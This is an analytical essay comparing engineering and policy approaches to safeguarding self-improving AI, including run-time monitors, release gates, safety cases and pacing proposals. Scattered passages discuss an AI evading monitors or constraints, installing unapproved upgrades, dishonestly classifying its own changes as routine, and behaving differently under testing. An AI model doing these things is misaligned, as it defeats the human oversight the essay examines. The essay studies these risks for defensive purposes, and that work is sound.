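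People keep agreements partly because they fear punishment or want to go on trading, so the economist Robin Hanson had suggested that they could live well alongside far more capable robots, provided the robots obeyed the law. Yampolskiy and Fox reply that a self-improving AI might become much stronger than humanity, and could then evade monitoring, resist punishment and do without anything people had to offer. Intelligence would not make it kind either, since a system can pursue almost any goal intelligently. They conclude that safety has to come from the AI's goals, which must survive every upgrade. They expect the AI to help by protecting its own goals, as Omohundro had predicted.

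Yampolskiy and Fox reject several alternatives. They argue that rules such as Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics fail because no list covers every situation and a smarter agent can get around any constraint. They also consider copying human morality inadequate, since people often do wrong by their own standards. They oppose automatically giving rights to intelligent machines, and would build AI as a tool that doesn't suffer or want freedom.

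They accept confining an AI, but only as a stopgap. For example, a scientist who has already thought of two possible cures for cancer, each needing three years of work, could ask a confined AI which to try first. A bad answer would waste three years, but it would not let the AI introduce a dangerous design of its own. Until better methods exist, they want expert boards to review AI research, with powers ranging from supervising it to banning work that might lead to AGI.

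Yampolskiy and Fox argue mainly against machine ethics. They do not compare their proposal with aircraft certification or backup controllers, so they have not shown that existing engineering fails. Their own scheme also needs a constraint, because somebody must be able to stop an upgrade if an outside examiner finds a flaw in its proof. An AI that can get round every constraint could install the upgrade anyway. They could answer that an AI with good goals would wait for permission, but then the first version must have good goals. To ensure that, they would need to specify "the entire ensemble of human values", which is far harder than specifying a maximum water level.

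They acknowledge that errors multiply as systems become more complex, that a single bug would void the guarantee, and that a short circuit could introduce a bug after the design was finished. They also acknowledge that Löb's theorem may prevent an AI from proving that its successor is safe.

### Methods that already allow change

If existing methods can already keep a changing system safe, the case for a new science is weaker. Each of the methods below lets a system change without a full review every time, and each relies on something that does not change:

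| Method | What stays fixed | What may change | Outside the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan for changes approved in advance | The device's intended use, the test methods and the pass marks | Whatever the plan describes, such as retraining on new data | The manufacturer will probably need a new approval |
| Assurance case completed while the software runs | The requirements, the program that makes the changes and the fail-safe | Settings and the choice of components | The system enters its fail-safe |
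| Run-time assurance | The safety limits, the monitor and usually the backup controller | Anything in the main controller's program | The backup controller takes over |

### Approving a medical device's future versions

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used to require a new application for each significant change to a medical device. A law passed in December 2022, now 21 U.S.C. § 360e–4, lets the agency approve a plan for future changes along with the device. The manufacturer can then make any change consistent with the plan without applying again. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) applies this approach to devices that use AI.

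In the webinar *Final Guidance* (2025), FDA officials described a plan in three parts. The first lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The second explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, with pass marks chosen in advance. The third assesses the risks of each change alone and of all the changes together. The officials recommended including only a few changes, each specific enough to test. They accepted that a device may update itself automatically, but suggested setting clear limits on how far these updates can go.

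One example is an imaging system that highlights possible cancers while a doctor is looking. Its plan allows retraining to make detection faster, as long as the system's sensitivity and specificity (how reliably it flags cancers and ignores healthy tissue) stay above set levels. If retraining makes the system 20% faster and just as accurate, the manufacturer may release the new version without asking the FDA. But the manufacturer needs a new approval to use a different dose of the imaging drug, because the plan did not mention the dose.

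Fixed pass marks also guard against bio-creep, the buildup of small losses over successive updates. If a program starts by detecting 90% of cancers and loses one percentage point with each update, a fixed minimum of 89% stops the second update. A similar legal safeguard applies to new products, which often win approval by comparison with a device already on the market. Manufacturers may compare a new product only with the originally approved version of that device, not a version changed since then under a plan.

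This is a gate in the sense used for self-modifying AI, and a regulator can use it to approve versions that don't exist yet. It works because a device for finding cancers has a narrow purpose and a measurable error rate. A general-purpose AI's intended use could be almost anything a person does at a computer. Recursive self-improvement would also change the retraining method, which the FDA's plans specify in advance. A developer could still get approval for a series of narrow changes, but would need new approval whenever the system found a better way to improve itself.

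### Safety arguments that the software completes

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use and environment. Regulators increasingly require one in fields such as nuclear power and air traffic control. The argument breaks a large claim into smaller ones. For example, the claim that a heating system's software is safe might rest on a simulation of the part that controls the heat, tests of the part that monitors it, and a proof that the two are independent.

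*Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2017) describes software that completes its own assurance case, the argument that it meets its requirements, while it runs. Before deployment, engineers verify the controller that will make the changes and write an argument with gaps for evidence gathered at runtime. While the system runs, the controller measures current conditions, enters the measurements into a mathematical model, and searches for settings that meet the requirements. The results fill the gaps, so each change produces a new version of the assurance case. A human operator can approve this version before the change takes effect, or auditors can inspect it later.

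Their main example is an underwater vehicle that measures the sea. It must take at least 20 accurate measurements for every 10 metres it travels, and its sensors may use no more than 120 joules over that distance. Suppose it moves at 2 metres per second and its sensor takes 5 measurements per second. Each measurement uses 4 joules, and 90% are accurate. In 10 metres the vehicle takes 25 measurements, about 22 of them accurate, and uses 100 joules. If the sensor slows to 4 measurements per second, the vehicle takes only 18 accurate measurements in 10 metres. The controller could then reduce the speed to 1.6 metres per second, which restores the original totals. If the controller finds no suitable settings within 2 seconds, the vehicle must stop.

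Engineers can verify before the mission that the vehicle will always be able to stop. They can't verify the other requirements so early, because nobody knows how the sensors will behave. This division is sensible, and self-improving AI could use it too. People would prove in advance whatever doesn't depend on the new version and require fresh evidence for the rest.

However, the division depends on the controller staying the same. The vehicle chooses its speed and which sensors to switch on, but never rewrites the program that makes these choices. If it did, the evidence gathered before the mission would no longer apply. Calinescu and colleagues also assume that the requirements are correct and leave their justification to other methods. Stopping is a good fail-safe here only because a motionless vehicle in the sea is unlikely to hurt anyone, and it would not be an option for an aircraft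 in flight.

### A simple controller that can take over

In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out while turning his F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Hobbs and colleagues use this rescue to introduce run-time assurance, the general method behind the tank's backup controller. A monitor checks whether the main controller, which may be a person or a neural network, is still giving safe commands, and hands control to a simpler backup if it is not. Engineers call this a Simplex architecture when the system switches completely from one controller to the other. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares it to a driving instructor's car with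 two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. The hard part is deciding when the backup should take over.

The monitor has to act before an accident becomes unavoidable. Suppose a car is $d$ metres from a wall and travels towards it at $v$ metres per second, and its brakes can slow it by $a$ metres per second every second. It needs $v^2/(2a)$ metres to stop, so it is safe only if

$$v^2 \le 2ad$$

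Before passing on a command, the monitor calculates where the car would be one step later. If the inequality would still hold, the car follows the command. Otherwise, the backup brakes. Braking also preserves the inequality, so it holds at every step, whatever the main controller does. The inequality is the same kind of invariant as the tank's.

Engineers therefore don't have to repeat the proof when the main controller changes. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the main controller may be complex and adaptive and doesn't have to provide any guarantee. This is very attractive for self-improving AI. It also contradicts Yampolskiy and Fox's claim that simple constraints have "no value" against a smarter AI. As long as the model of the car is right and all commands pass through the monitor, the main controller cannot drive the car into the wall, however intelligent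 it is.

Even the backup can be an unverified program. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) describe a design that checks the backup's plans while the system runs. Hobbs and colleagues explain that such a system stays safe by always keeping one plan that leads to a safe state, such as a holding pattern for an aircraft. It allows a new command only if the backup can supply another such plan from the resulting position and that plan passes the check. Otherwise, it follows the plan it already has. Mehmood and colleagues used this design to prevent collisions among groups of simulated F-16s, with neural networks that sometimes gave unsafe commands. Both controllers could improve over time under this design, because each plan is in effect a safety certificate for the next few moments.

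*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the main controller. The guarantee is lost if the monitor or the backup crashes, perhaps because all three share a computer. Extra copies of a component don't help if they all contain the same mistake, which *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes as a common problem with learned components. Its remedy is to use different algorithms or sensors. If one AI wrote the main controller, the monitor and the backup, all three might well contain the same mistakes.

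The F-16's system is also deliberately limited. It must not intervene during landing or refuelling in the air, or when the aircraft is too slow for the manoeuvre, and pilots can switch it off. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary intervention would probably lead pilots to do so. The designers therefore ranked avoiding harm and interference above preventing collisions. AI developers may be similarly tempted to disable a safeguard that interrupts useful work too often. Hobbs and colleagues add that run-time assurance should increase confidence in a system, but that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller.

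### Accidents in which every part works

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues in her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that many accidents happen without any component failing, because the requirements were wrong or because parts that each worked as intended interacted in a way nobody had foreseen. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999. Its software probably treated signals caused by the unfolding legs as a touchdown and shut off the engines too early. The software did what its requirements called for, so a proof that it met them would not have prevented the loss.

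The tank could have the same problem. Suppose its supply pipe also feeds a second tank, and all the water goes to one tank when the other's inlet shuts. Each controller provably shuts its own inlet above 95 litres, on the assumption that at most 5 litres flow in per step. When the first tank is full, its controller shuts the inlet and 10 litres per step flow into the second, which can rise from 95 to 105. The first controller's fallback can therefore flood the second tank even though both programs are correct.

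Hobbs and colleagues describe a similar conflict between safeguards. An aircraft may have one backup that avoids the ground and another that keeps it out of forbidden airspace. If both dangers arise together, a system that deals with the ground first may steer the aircraft into the forbidden airspace. A single system that combines both safeguards can find a better manoeuvre, but it costs much more to develop.

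Leveson's method starts with the accidents people want to prevent and looks at how the whole system, including its operators and managers, keeps them from happening. For each action a controller can take, analysts ask when it would be dangerous to take it, not take it, or take it at the wrong time or for the wrong duration. Asking this about "shut the inlet" would give them a good chance of discovering the neighbour's tank. The method thus helps people decide what to prove, and formal verification can then prove that the two controllers together meet the corrected requirement.

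An AI with perfectly human-friendly values could still cause an accident if it had wrong information about another system, as the software had about the lander's legs. Proving that the values survive each upgrade would not rule this out, which is a difficulty for Yampolskiy and Fox. Leveson's method does not easily solve the problem of self-improvement either, since analysts have to reconsider the interactions whenever a new version acts differently.

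### When the established methods stop working

The established methods work only if people can bound the range of change in advance and a fallback stays adequate. Self-improvement can break both conditions, sometimes unintentionally.

Suppose the car's brakes slow it by 5 metres per second every second. At 20 metres per second it needs 40 metres to stop, so the monitor lets it travel at that speed 50 metres from the wall. The main controller then calculates that the car can deliver more goods by towing a trailer, and attaches one. The extra weight halves the braking, so the car now needs 80 metres to stop. The monitor still calculates 40, so it acts too late. The original proof assumed that the car's weight would stay the same, and the trailer changed the weight without changing the main controller's program.

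A fallback can also become inadequate as people come to rely on the new version. If a better controller lets the tank supply twice as many houses, shutting the inlet for a day leaves twice as many people without water. For a general-purpose AI, the obvious fallback is to switch it off and return to an earlier version. That fails if copies are running elsewhere, or if the earlier version cannot do the work people now depend on.

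Defenders of ordinary engineering can reply that these are familiar failures of change control. A change impact analysis would cover the trailer, and the FDA would require a new application for a use outside the plan. A self-improving system could likewise change freely within approved limits and stop for review before gaining a new tool, a new use or a new way of improving itself. Such pauses would slow development but require no new science. The next section takes up proposals of this kind for the most advanced AI.

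Yampolskiy and Fox have a better case when an AI can evade the monitor and is so general that nobody can list its hazards. No existing standard covers such a system. But the alternative they propose, a proof that its values will last, is not available either. Without one, someone would still have to decide whether to allow the next upgrade.

Change control also depends on who classifies the change. Under the FDA's rules, the manufacturer first decides whether an update falls within its plan, and it has legal reasons to be careful. If a self-improving AI classified its own updates, a mistaken or dishonest version could call every change routine. People, or a checker that the AI cannot modify, would have to make the decision, and they would need to know about the trailer as well as the code.

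## Safety methods proposed for AI that improves AI

*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) uses a simple program, not the AI, to classify each proposed change by comparing the system's new rules with its old ones. A change that only makes the rules stricter can take effect automatically after passing a fixed series of tests. A person must approve any change that loosens the rules.

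The tank's controller could lower its own cut-off from 95 litres to 90, but a person would have to approve raising it to 97. This rule is easy to enforce, although a stricter limit isn't always safer. If a second tank shares the supply pipe, shutting the first tank's inlet earlier sends the extra water to the second tank sooner. A system that tightens its rules after every near miss may also eventually block useful work, and people then have to decide how far to loosen the rules.

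### Release gates around a fixed core

Soni's program, Antahkarana, runs AI agents. A language model can propose any action, but a component called the control ring decides whether to allow it. If the ring allows an action, it issues a token that permits only that action, works once and soon expires. The parts of the program that affect the outside world act only with a matching token. This is a form of run-time assurance, with the ring as the monitor.

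With release gates, developers write the tests that a new feature has to pass before they write the feature. Each test must check a claim that a measurement could refute, such as "no injected instruction causes a real action". Developers also rerun all the earlier tests, so that a new feature can't break an old guarantee unnoticed. When the system later proposes changes to itself, those changes have to meet targets that the system did not choose.

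The order of the gates matters too. Antahkarana first had to show that people could reconstruct its past decisions from logs, that it withstood attacks, and that it could learn from feedback without loosening its limits. It then had to show that a supervisor could stop any agent within one time step and that customers' data stayed separate. Soni let it propose changes to its own rules only after it had passed these gates. Six later releases added features such as long-term memory, teams of agents and, finally, changes meant to make the system more capable.

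Soni's proof covers only his simplified model of the ring, the tokens and the controls for stopping an agent. The model can reach only 291 states, and three properties always hold: no action happens without a valid token, no agent acts in any step after a supervisor has stopped it, and no token works twice. These are invariants like the tank's, but a checker established them by examining every state.

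A faulty checker might report "safe" for every model, so Soni also tested the checker on models with deliberate flaws, where it had to find the shortest route to a violation. It found a way round the ring in four steps, a reused token in five, and an agent that acted after a stop order in eight. Other verification projects could copy this precaution, which takes little effort.

The model also has to match the real program. Soni replayed records through the model, which accepted all one million records of permitted behaviour and rejected the one record of an action that bypassed the ring. The million records were synthetic, so although they are evidence that the model allows what it should, they are not evidence that the real program never does anything else.

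For changes that make the system more capable, the gate has five conditions:

- The change brings a real gain and passes tests against attack.
- The system cannot edit the acceptance criteria.
- People can undo the change in one step.
- The tests are not all old ones.
- The gain is in answers that an outside check confirms, not in the model's confidence.

Soni checked that the gate decides correctly for all 72 possible combinations of its inputs. He then tried it on a small language model, whose accuracy on held-out questions rose from 20% to 70%. The gate rejected one change that only made the model more confident and another that made it less accurate.

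Checking the 72 combinations proves that the gate rejects a change when its input is "no verified gain", but not that a "verified gain" input is correct. That input comes from a test, which a change can pass by luck or because the test is incomplete. The evidence about attacks is also statistical. Antahkarana blocked all 432 attacks in one test, which shows with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.7% of similar attacks would succeed. An attacker with thousands of attempts, or a new kind of attack, might still get through.

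Soni acknowledges that the checked models are small, that they leave out everything the system has learned, and that he graded his own work. Leaving out the learned parts matters most, because the ring relies on a learned score for how risky an action is. If a harmful action gets a low risk score, the ring issues a valid token, and the harm occurs without violating any of the three proved properties.

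Soni's main result is that the core rules stayed the same through all six later releases. That is encouraging, but an unchanged guard can become inadequate, as the car's monitor did when the car began to tow a trailer. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes this problem for robots. A new controller may break the assumptions that a guard relies on, and after a change to its reset routine, the robot may end up in an unsafe position. If the robot also revises how it learns, the safeguards may have to cover entirely different things.

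### A safety case for each version

Somebody therefore has to judge, for every version, whether the evidence as a whole is still good enough. Engineers set out such evidence in a safety case, an assurance case about safety. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, provide a template for updates. Its main claim is "AI system X remains acceptably safe after update U", and it needs four kinds of support:

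1. The developer followed a set procedure for making the change.
2. Safety tests show no statistically significant decline from the previous version or another comparable system.
3. Measurements taken during use stay within limits that the developer declared in advance.
4. Records show that somebody re-examined and approved the safety case.

Developers would write a safety case, and a government body or an accredited third party would check it. A registry would store each approved version so others could trace what changed. Proofs can support some claims, for instance that the system cannot leave its container, but most of the evidence would come from tests.

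The second kind of support is weaker than it sounds. Suppose a model refuses 98% of 500 dangerous requests, and each update lowers its true refusal rate by one percentage point. A test of that size usually can't distinguish a one-point drop from chance, so most updates would show no significant decline. After ten updates, the model would refuse only 88%. This gradual decline is another case of bio-creep, so the limits declared in advance matter more, provided they stay fixed.

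Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety cases for advanced AI usually start too late, since most address only whether to deploy a finished model. In aviation, engineers argue that an engine is safe because they reduced the dangers at every stage of its design as well as testing it. Feakins and colleagues want an AI safety case to start before training and continue until the model's retirement. Otherwise, they warn, it can become "paper safety", which only approves what a company has already decided to do. This matters especially for recursive self-improvement, because a company may use a model to build its successor long before releasing that model.

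Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgement while companies pressed them to approve, so dangerous models would probably pass. He also thinks that blocking only dangerous deployments would leave too little margin for safety, because a thief could steal a company's methods even if the company never deployed the model. He would slow development first and let the science of risk assessment catch up.

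### When stricter checks should start

A company whose AI designs and trains its own successor needs stricter safeguards than one that uses AI to correct spelling in its code, but it is hard to decide where between these the stricter rules should begin. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit, has started a research initiative on this question with an $875,000 grant. It notes that there are no agreed signals for when self-improvement should trigger closer monitoring. Krystal Jackson, who leads the work, asks in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* how to distinguish routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which arrangements need stronger safeguards. The institute plans to write guidance with developers and researchers.

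One possible threshold for stricter checks is the share of a company's research that AI leads. Claude's share at Anthropic had passed 25% by August, so a threshold at that level would already have triggered them. But the figure counts routine and crucial work together, and Claude models did the grading. If passing the threshold slowed the company down, both the company and its models might have a reason to classify tasks differently. A threshold based on permissions, such as whether an AI can launch a large training run without a person's approval, would be harder to manipulate.

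*MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) reviews OpenAI's plan for regulating advanced AI. It finds that the plan describes how federal law would override state law in much more detail than how to measure risks, define thresholds or set up the bodies that would assess companies. The rest of the plan depends on those measurements, thresholds and bodies.

### Guarantees designed in advance

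The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) wants to follow the example of modern cryptography instead of testing finished systems for faults and patching them. Designers of early ciphers patched them each time somebody broke them. Modern cryptographers define exactly what an attacker must be unable to do, then design a scheme and prove that it meets the definition under stated mathematical assumptions. Some of their schemes have withstood decades of attack by ever faster computers.

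RESI's founders have experience with this kind of work. Shafi Goldwasser co-invented zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Vinod Vaikuntanathan is also a cryptographer, and Adam Tauman Kalai left OpenAI's safety team to start the institute. They plan to produce definitions of safety, mechanisms that satisfy them, and theorems about what no mechanism can achieve. They also want to know when guarantees for separate systems still hold after the systems are combined. The guarantees for the two tanks, for example, failed when the tanks shared a pipe.

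Cryptography is an encouraging precedent, but an easier case. A cipher has a narrow job, so its designers can define security in a few lines. Even then, Rabin's definition left out an attack that broke his system. A cipher also doesn't rewrite itself. For self-improving AI, RESI would need a definition of safety that covers systems able to do almost anything, and a theorem that one version's guarantee carries over to the next.

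The institute has not yet chosen the topics of its working groups, so there is no guarantee to evaluate so far. When asked whether the approach is fast enough, it answers "It has to be". It expects AI tools to speed up the research, and some results to be useful before the whole theory is ready. Even a modest result could help, such as a way for a company to prove to outsiders that its model had passed a test without revealing the model. Outsiders would then not have to rely on the company's own claim.

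### What Anthropic does without proof

Companies are not waiting for a theory of provably safe AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the right choices can make the risks of AI very small, though never zero. He proposes slowing AI development but rejects a pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He has also announced two steps that Anthropic is taking on its own.

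Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, because it had decided that it first needed better security for the model's weights and better alignment. Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay.

The second is a waiting period. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research that makes future models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment. He would like the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days for models with significantly greater capabilities, and to let a government agency extend it. He aims to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which each AI builds the next without human involvement or understanding.

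Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates what these measures would achieve in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). His figures are medians with wide uncertainty:

| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
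| 60- to 90-day wait, from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

In Lifland's model, the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's other research continued during the delay, and its findings can go into the delayed model. The waiting period postpones dangerous capabilities for longer because it applies to every new generation of models.

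The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks a 14-day wait is far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that nobody could stop AI after six more generations of Claude, and a 14-day wait for each would add 84 days. He thinks a company that might destroy the world should stop, whatever its competitors do. Amodei counters that six weeks is a lot in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

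The 14 days end on a fixed date whatever the new model is like, so neither step sets a condition the model must meet. The steps improve safety only if someone uses the time to examine the model and can act on what they find.

Anthropic has begun to bring in outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's, and Amodei wants the law to require every leading developer to do the same. The evaluators would judge whether a company's safety measures are adequate and confirm that they work as described. Amodei would give the government the power to block a model's training and internal use as well as its public release. Anthropic had already proposed regular risk reports and independent evaluation in *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

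An outside evaluator's access to a company doesn't guarantee the public good evidence. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic commissioned METR's report on Anthropic's research speed, and that METR has close ties to the industry it monitors. The report came out shortly before Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public. Anthropic said it redacted evidence because it might help competitors, which is plausible, but outsiders cannot check this.

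### Limits on self-improvement itself

Mark Brakel, global director of policy at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, endorses a call by the UN's human rights chief in *We must pressure AI companies* (2026). Brakel wants countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, "until the research to make it safe has been done". He also wants binding oversight and investment in hardware that could verify a future agreement between the United States and China.

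In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping the share of computing power that a company may spend on making AI more capable, with an independent auditor verifying the company's figures. They roughly estimate that a cap of 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They don't think this alone would prevent an AI takeover, so they would use the year to negotiate something more lasting. Westover suggests barring models from AI research for their first six months.

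These proposals and the earlier ones amount to four positions:

| Position | What people would prove | What they would only test | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| No self-improvement without proof | That every successor meets the specification | Whether the specification and world model fit reality | A proof checker, once people have agreed on the specification |
| Step-by-step empirical assurance | Little or nothing about the model | Each new version | The company today, and also the government under Amodei's plan |
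| Proof for a small fixed core | The rules that control actions and changes | Everything the system has learned | A program for stricter rules, a person for looser ones |
| Limits on self-improvement | Nothing about the AI | Whether companies keep to the limits | Governments |

For language models, requiring a proof for every successor would currently amount to a ban, because nobody can state "the successor is safe" in a provable form. The requirement does have a clear end point, whereas Brakel does not explain how anyone would know that the research was complete. Step-by-step testing lets development continue, but it is weakest against rare disasters and against models that behave differently in tests than when the stakes are real.

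A fixed core is compatible with any of the other positions. A company could prove today that its models cannot start a training run without a signed approval. That proof would make a waiting period or a cap easier to enforce, but it would not help the person responsible for signing decide whether to approve a run.

### What the safeguards are supposed to prepare for

Conitzer doubts that people understand recursive self-improvement well enough to choose among such conditions. When his working group tried to list conditions for going ahead, one member declined because he couldn't imagine a reasonable list. The others suggested conditions ranging from fixing security holes to making sure the AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes.

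Conitzer thinks the suggestions differed so much because people had different outcomes in mind. The process might fizzle out. If it took off, he distinguishes three levels:

- AI becomes much better at what it does now, such as hacking and proving theorems, but stays mostly within the digital world.
- AI also acts on its own in the physical world, for instance by running robot factories, but people can still follow its reasoning.
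- AI thinks in ways that people cannot grasp, so they could not give it useful feedback even if it asked.

Conitzer compares people at the third level to a dog whose owner asks whether to move to Japan or Turkey. A verified firewall would help at the first level. At the second, a proof would also need a model of factories and robots. At the third, people might not be able to write the specification, or to tell whether the AI had translated it correctly into its own concepts. He knows of no good argument for expecting one level over another, and is not sure many people have thought about it.

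Some researchers hope that AI will do the alignment research itself. Conitzer welcomes its help but considers full automation close to a contradiction. If people hand over all further alignment work to an AI, building that AI is the last alignment work they do, so they have to get it right. He doubts they can do so without understanding the scenarios they are trying to prevent.

He also examines why a company might start the process even if it thought the risk too high. Suppose that starting it is worth 1 to the company that does so, and that each process started causes expected damage $r$ to both of two rivals. If the damage adds up, one company's results are:

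| | The other company starts | The other company refrains |
|---|---|---|
| It starts | $1-2r$ | $1-r$ |
| It refrains | $-r$ | $0$ |

Starting changes a company's own result by $1-r$, whatever the other company does. If $r$ is below 1, both companies start. If $r$ is between ½ and 1, both end up worse off than if neither had started, which is the Prisoner's Dilemma. If $r$ is above 1, even a selfish company does better by not starting.

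However, a second such process may add no risk, because these processes may either always end in disaster or never do. In that case, a company whose rival has already started gains 1 by starting too, however large $r$ is. With $r = 1.5$, each company gets $-0.5$ if both start and 0 if neither does, and neither company can gain by changing its decision alone in either case. Conitzer compares the companies to neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. If one neighbour is going to light candles anyway, the other might as well enjoy some too, but both would be better off if neither lit any.

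In this version, a company that considers the risk too high should refrain if it is confident that its rivals will too. Audits of computing power, and hardware that verifies agreements, could provide that confidence, which is a good argument for developing them whatever one thinks of proofs about AI. But the companies also need a rough estimate of $r$, which would probably differ greatly between Conitzer's three levels. He concludes that nobody can say recursive self-improvement is safe as long as people don't understand the risks.
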